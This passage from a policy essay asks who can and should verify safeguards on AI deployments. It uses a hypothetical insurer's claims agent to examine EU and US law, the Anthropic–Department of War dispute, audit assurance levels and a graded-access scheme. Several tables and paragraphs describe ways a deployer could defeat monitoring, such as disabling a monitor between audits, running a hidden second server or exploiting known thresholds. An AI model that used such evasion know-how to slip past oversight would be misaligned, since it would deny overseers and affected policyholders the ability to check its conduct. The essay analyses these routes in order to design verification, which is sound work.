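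It is less clear whether switching off a safeguard is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Removing the only point at which a person could stop the agent would probably qualify. Raising an approval threshold from 5,000 to 6,000 euros probably would not, but an insurer could make a similar increase every few months. The Act's wording does not make clear when a series of small changes amounts to a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

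### What the authorities can inspect

The authorities' powers follow a different timetable from the duties they enforce. Article 74 of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national financial supervisor is in most cases the responsible authority for high-risk AI that an insurer uses in its insurance business.

The provider of a high-risk system must give this authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and has already exhausted the available tests and documents or found them insufficient.

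Source code and training data describe the system the provider built. To learn what payment limit was in force on the insurer's server last Tuesday, the authority would have to use its general powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on product inspections. The AI Act extends that law to AI systems. Those powers let the authority demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and obtain samples under a false identity. Article 74 of the AI Act allows it to inspect and sample remotely. Submitting test claims undercover resembles buying a suspect appliance undercover, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept the comparison.

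Some cases need two authorities. If one AI company makes both the model and the agent product, the AI Office supervises that company while the insurer stays under its national supervisor. The AI Office can order the company to give access to its system and preserve its data. A national supervisor that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to step in, but may wait up to four months for an answer. If the evidence is in a log that the company keeps for only six months, that wait could use up most of the time before the log is deleted.

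Until December 2027, inspectors will have few duties to enforce with these powers against a deployer like the insurer. Even if they can enter its building, they can take enforcement action only if it has broken a rule.

### State law in the United States

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and health insurers that use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary. They must open the tool to the state regulator for audits and compliance reviews, so the regulator can ask how the tool is set up as well as how the insurer says it uses it. A doctor or another qualified professional, not the AI alone, must make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The law does not cover property insurance claims, such as those for a burst pipe.

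Many other states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. It warns insurers that regulators may ask how they govern, test and monitor their AI systems, including those that handle claims. The bulletin describes what regulators expect under existing insurance law and does not create a separate inspection regime for AI.

### What outsiders could demand from the insurer today

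In December 2026, the most useful law for the European insurer with the 5,000-euro limit was the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which was not written for AI and has applied to most EU insurers since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. Under its detailed rules, the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out, and insurers must protect their logs against tampering and deletion. A developer who raises the payment limit without anyone else's involvement would put the insurer in breach of these rules, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

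DORA also helps supervisors check records that the insurer does not hold. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the insurer's contract with the model's provider must give the insurer and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the provider. The supervisor could then compare the model named in the insurer's log with the one named in the provider's usage records.

| Outsider | What it could demand in December 2026 | What would remain hard to establish |
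|---|---|---|
| Insurance supervisor | Change records, approvals, logs and an inspection of the premises; often the provider's records too | Whether the insurer ran an unrecorded second system |
| Data protection authority | Information about how the agent uses personal data, and access to the equipment that processes it | Whether the insurer followed payment rules that have nothing to do with personal data |
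| National AI authority | Evidence on the few AI Act rules that already apply, such as the ban on certain practices | Whether the agent's logs and oversight are adequate, since no duty covers them |
| Policyholder | A copy of their own data and, after a fully automated refusal with serious effects, an explanation and a human review | Whether the monitor was on for anyone else's claim |
| Researcher or journalist | Only what the insurer agrees to show | Nearly everything about the configuration |

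The supervisor has by far the strongest position, but unlike the Nevada agent inspecting a casino, it has no independently approved version to compare against. The insurer approves its own configuration and writes its own change records, so the supervisor would still have to check them against outside records, such as the bank's list of payments.

Policyholders can sometimes get some evidence of whether a person reviewed their claim. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to know when, and for what purpose, a company's staff looked at their data, though the company does not normally have to name the employees. If an insurer insists that a person reviewed a refused claim, the policyholder could therefore ask for the dates on which staff opened the file. If nobody opened it before the refusal went out, the policyholder would have good grounds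 for a complaint to the supervisor.

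## Who should be able to verify an AI deployment

Existing law determines who may inspect the insurer's claims agent, but it doesn't settle which outsiders should be able to check a deployment or how much they should see.

### The argument for outside verification

The argument has four premises:

1. Some safeguards protect people other than the deployer.
2. The deployer may gain by weakening those safeguards.
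3. The deployer's internal checks answer to the deployer.
4. Someone independent could check the safeguards without doing more harm than the check prevents.

If all four are true, someone independent should be able to check how the safeguard is set, though the deployer would still decide the setting. This applies only to safeguards that protect others, so it gives nobody a right to inspect the sandbox that keeps a coding agent away from the insurer's own database.

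Legal penalties for bad results protect outsiders only when victims know they have been wronged. This weakens one objection to premise 1, which is that policyholders can already sue over a wrongful refusal whether or not the insurer had a monitor. On that view, regulators could penalise wrongful refusals and let the insurer choose how to avoid them. But someone with a flooded kitchen who receives a confidently worded refusal letter may never learn that the policy covered the damage. Policyholders who never learn this won't sue, so they need the monitor most.

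Reputation is the best reason to doubt premise 2. An insurer known for refusing valid claims loses customers, so honesty may be more profitable. However, a good reputation only gives the insurer more to lose if someone detects the change, and does not make detection more likely. Volkswagen cheated despite its good reputation.

Premise 3 is too simple for many companies. Internal auditors often report to the board instead of to managers, and some directors have no other tie to the company. Staff who work with the system every day may also notice a suspicious change sooner than a visitor would. These checks can restrain a developer or a single manager, but they are much weaker when the leadership wants the safeguard off or when senior people decide what the board hears. At Volkswagen, even a supervisor responsible for product safety helped hide the emissions cheating.

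Premise 4 is the hardest to defend, because every verifier has its own interests and needs access that it could misuse. Whether the premise is true depends on who does the checking and what they see.

### Seven possible verifiers

| Verifier | What it could see at the insurer | Competence | Its own interest | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal security and the board | Everything, in principle | Staff know the systems; directors may not | Pay and careers depend on the insurer | Gives way to the people who gain |
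| Provider | Requests to its model and the replies | Knows the model but not insurance | Wants to keep paying customers | Overlooks misuse, or imposes its own preferences |
| Customers and counterparties | Their own dealings, and any proof attached to them | Varies widely | Want their own contracts honoured | Ignore harm to anyone else |
| Independent auditors | Whatever a contract or law opens to them | High, but experts are scarce | Want to be hired again | Go easy on a client that pays them |
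| Regulators | Records and premises | Know insurance; often lack AI engineers | A public mandate, under political pressure | Arrive late, or grow too close to the industry |
| Liability insurers | What the applicant discloses, and any audit they require | Good at pricing familiar risks | Want to pay out less | Ignore harm that leads to no lawsuit |
| The public | Decisions, and whatever the insurer publishes | Varies widely | Fair treatment, or a news story | Each person sees only one case |

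Counterparties will have more reason to verify a deployment as agents start to deal with each other. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no common authority. At each step, the deployer holds fewer of the controls. If the insurer's agent negotiates repair bills with the agent of a chain of garages, each company will want to know what the other's agent is authorised to agree to. But a counterparty's interests can conflict with the policyholder's. A reinsurer, which bears part of the cost of large claims, saves money when the insurer wrongly refuses one.

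Liability insurers, which would cover the claims insurer against lawsuits, could charge less to companies that prove their safeguards are on. But they would bear only the losses that lead to lawsuits. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 claims worth 10,000 euros each, and five policyholders sue. The policyholders have lost a million euros, but the liability insurer faces only about 50,000 euros plus legal costs, so it has little reason to demand an expensive monitor. Some liability insurers currently exclude harm from AI from their coverage, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

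The choice of verifier should depend on which staff the oversight has to guard against. Internal security is enough for a hurried claims handler who splits payments, since an outside audit would be far too expensive for finding these. If the risk is a developer or administrator with full rights, the verifier should be someone who does not share those rights, such as an internal auditor with a separate copy of the log. The provider's usage records can also help in that case.

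If a head of claims profits from a change to an AI deployment, the verifier has to be someone they neither choose nor pay, such as an outside auditor or an internal auditor who reports to the board.

If the whole insurer sets out to deceive, an auditor it has hired will see what it chooses to show. Only a regulator can then demand records the insurer would prefer to hide, and the regulator will still need evidence from the bank, the provider or an employee. The insurer's liability insurers and counterparties add little because they depend on what it tells them.

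### The provider: Anthropic, OpenAI and the US military

A provider sees every request to a model it hosts and can withdraw the model, so it may seem a natural verifier. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (also known as the Department of Defense) tested how far a provider can hold a customer to limits on use.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the military used Claude. Anthropic's policy for the military prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores.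 Anthropic therefore could not check whether the military was keeping to the contract.

In January 2026 the US Department of War adopted a strategy that requires "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors.

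The government held that the customer decides how to use the product within the law. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded access for "every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He argued that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". The magazine Security Management reported that a Department spokesman denied that the Department wanted AI weapons that operate without human involvement.

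The government also worried that a provider might make new demands later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told an appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A Department official said Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Any customer would be reluctant to depend on such a call during an emergency.

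When Anthropic refused the new terms, the Department designated it a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed. Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the district court set aside one designation, finding it unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could restrict what the military can do even without a remote "kill switch" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic made that request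 in October. Writing in late November, Morse expected the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and relied on technical access instead. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps full control of the safeguards around them, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that the Department does not cross its red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also says the contract holds the Department to current surveillance and weapons rules even if those rules change. But the published sentence on weapons bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where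 law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and it does not name a dated version of that policy.

OpenAI's arrangement lets the provider see far more than Anthropic could. A classifier in OpenAI's cloud could flag a request to track a list of named Americans, but it could not easily determine whether an analyst had legal authority for the search or what officials did with the answer. OpenAI is also the only source on how well the checks work. It earns money from the contract, and its stated remedy for a violation is to end that contract. An internal memo attributed to Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though he runs a competitor.

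A provider also has less leverage when the customer can easily replace it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies in May. A customer with that many suppliers can drop one that asks awkward questions.

Most customers are in a weaker position than the Department, and the danger for them is that the provider has too much control. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. A small insurer whose AI agent suddenly refused to read injury reports might wait much longer for help.

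The military dispute combined three powers that a contract could separate: writing the rule, blocking a request, and checking whether the customer follows the rule. A provider could have only the third. For instance, it could report the number of suspicious requests to a congressional committee with security clearance, which could investigate while the model kept running. The military would not have to fear a shutdown during an operation, and the public would have more than the Department's word to rely on.

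### What an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims. The last column of the table applies the levels to the insurer by analogy.

| Level | How the auditor works | Estimated cost | Ready, as of January 2026 | What it might catch at the insurer |
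|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests one system and largely accepts the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Now | Documents that describe no approval step |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | An approval step that staff skip in practice |
| AAL-3, high | Years; monitors continuously and can examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | A monitor that someone switches off between visits |
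| AAL-4, very high | Continuously, with hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | A hidden second server without the monitor |

The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, so nobody could buy an audit designed to hold up when an organisation lies to its auditor.

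The proposal does not cover the insurer. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' systems. They count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example by adding tool use. The claims agent uses tools, but it is a specialised product rather than a general-purpose system near the frontier, so it would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

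The idea behind the levels still suits deployers. The insurer's auditor could state in its report which facts it checked and which it accepted from management. A reader would then know whether the claim that "a person approves every large payment" was based on 400 matched bank records or on a conversation with the head of claims.

The insurer's auditor would also depend on someone else's audit of the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Even a perfect audit of the provider's model, like an attested test score, would not cover the insurer's payment limit.

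Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of how auditing can fail when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors see their task as more modest. Their remedies include waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body that oversees the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

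They prefer private auditors under public supervision to government auditors, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems or sell AI insurance, which would benefit from more private auditing, but the point about expertise is still reasonable. An insurance supervisor with two AI engineers cannot examine a hundred insurers' agents in depth, but it could repeat part of an auditor's work at five of them.

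### The costs of letting outsiders look

The insurer's instructions and fraud rules are trade secrets. Jin and colleagues consider it unrealistic to make developers run their agents openly for public audits, since competitors could copy the agents. They also doubt that a trusted auditor would work for agents that operate across many platforms, because no auditor has everyone's trust. Secrecy is a strong argument against publishing a configuration but a weaker one against confidential inspection, since companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers.

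Verification can also help attackers. A fraudster who learned that the monitor ignores claims below 2,000 euros would submit claims for 1,900. Each extra copy of the configuration gives attackers another chance to steal it. If five organisations each hold a copy and each has a 2 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent. The auditor should therefore read the configuration on the insurer's premises and take away only the audit's conclusions and a hash of the configuration.

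Detailed records also expose staff to surveillance, as they do inside the company. An auditor can usually work with codes instead of names, and a supervisor can ask for the names behind particular entries if it finds a problem.

Small firms are the least able to afford audits. A $300,000 audit would cost an insurer with $1 billion in annual revenue 0.03 percent of that revenue, but it would cost a broker with $2 million 15 percent. The $300,000 estimate is for auditing a frontier developer. Auditing a claims agent should be much cheaper, but even a tenth of that amount would be a heavy burden for the broker.

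Small firms could share the cost of an audit by using a standard product. If 1,000 brokers used the same agent with the same locked configuration, one $300,000 audit would cost each of them $300. Each broker would then only have to prove that it runs the audited version. But a broker who improved the agent could no longer rely on the shared audit, and a flaw the auditor missed would affect all 1,000 brokers.

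### The case for leaving control with the deployer

The insurer knows its business better than any outsider, including which claims are urgent and which warnings are usually false, and it answers in court for the result. If an auditor has to approve the configuration, the insurer can blame the auditor when something goes wrong, and policyholders may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

Outside approval would also delay good changes. Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday evening that the monitor is missing a type of wrongful refusal. If every change has to wait for an auditor, the faulty monitor keeps running all weekend. Over the years, the insurer might keep an outdated model because getting approval for a better one costs too much. Staff would also face one more procedure to work around.

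Leaving decisions with many deployers limits the damage from any one mistake. Fifty insurers that choose their own safeguards will make different errors, while a single auditor or provider could impose the same error on all of them. For public bodies, legitimacy also matters, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not the management of an AI company.

There is also little evidence that a costly new duty is needed, since there is no confirmed case of a deployer weakening an AI safeguard for money. A verification duty would burden every honest deployer to catch an unknown number of dishonest ones, some of whom might fake their safeguards in response.

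These are good reasons to let the insurer choose and change its safeguards, but most of them are not reasons to oppose a verifier who can inspect but not block. The insurer could fix its monitor on Friday evening and tell the auditor on Monday. It would remain responsible for the change and could still choose a different design from its competitors.

Two of the objections still apply despite that distinction. A right to look can turn into a power to decide, because managers who know that a supervisor reads every override may refuse one that policyholders need after a storm. The lack of confirmed cases, even if partly explained by secrecy, also counts against any expensive scheme. The sensible response is to start with inexpensive checks and demand more only where they reveal problems.

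### Graded access

Graded access gives each verifier only as much information as its task requires. At the insurer, it could work like this:

- **The policyholder gets a yes-or-no proof.** Each refusal letter carries a code. The policyholder enters it on a website, which answers whether the approved monitor examined that refusal. The answer relies on attestation and reveals nothing about how the monitor works.
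- **The auditor gets the configuration.** It sees the model, the instructions, the monitor's settings, the payment limit and the list of people who can change them. It tests the monitor on old claims with known answers and decides which version counts as approved.
- **The supervisor gets the records.** When it has grounds, it can read the logs, the approvals and the claim files with names, and compare them with the records of the bank and the provider.

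Nobody has to trust any one verifier completely. Salfeld-Nebgen builds the payment gate on the same principle, so no decision depends on one gatekeeper alone. Five hypothetical changes at the insurer show where the scheme works and where it fails.

| Change | Policyholder's proof | Auditor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer raises the payment limit to 50,000 euros | Still "yes", since it covers only refusals | Sees the new limit at its next check | Can find out who changed it and which payments followed |
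| The head of claims has the monitor loosened, with proper signatures | "No", if the proof covers the monitor's settings | Sees the new settings and measures what the monitor now misses | Can find out who asked for the change |
| The insurer refuses claims from a second server without the monitor | No valid proof for those letters | Sees nothing wrong if the insurer shows only the first server | Finds more refusals than proofs |
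| Staff paste claims into a private chatbot, then send the refusals through the monitor | Still "yes" | Probably sees nothing | Might learn of it from staff |
| The auditor knowingly approves a useless monitor | Still "yes" | Hides the problem | Finds it by repeating the tests |

The proof is most useful against the second server, which an ordinary audit could miss. Suppose the insurer sends 800 refusals a year from that server. If one policyholder in a hundred checks the code, and the insurer cannot predict who will, the chance that nobody checks any of the letters is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03 percent. Even if only one in a thousand checks, the insurer has a 55 percent chance of being exposed within a year, so a few policyholders who check can protect the rest.

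That calculation holds only if someone acts on a failed check. A policyholder who sees an error message may blame the website and give up. The supervisor should therefore run the website and receive every failed check automatically, which would also stop the insurer from setting up a page that always shows "yes". A few failures might be technical faults, but 20 in a month would give the supervisor grounds to ask for the records.

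The answer should also avoid the word "verified", which would suggest that the refusal was correct and might lead a policyholder to drop a valid complaint. "The approved monitor examined this refusal" is accurate, and the letter could add what share of wrongful refusals the monitor missed in the auditor's last test. If it missed almost half, a policyholder with a good case would know to appeal anyway.

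The table also shows that the scheme does little about shadow AI, and that a raised payment limit could go unnoticed until the auditor's next visit. The insurer's internal controls have to deal with both. This is acceptable for the payment limit, which mainly protects the insurer's own money, but less so for the chatbot, because staff paste policyholders' medical letters into it.

Graded access is harder to arrange when the deployer is a government. The supervisor must be independent of the deployer, so a military department's records would have to go to a court or a legislative committee with security clearance. Giving affected people a yes-or-no proof may be impossible, because an agency that sent one to everyone whose data its AI had searched would be telling them that they were under surveillance. An insurer doesn't have this problem, since the policyholder already knows that the claim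 was refused.
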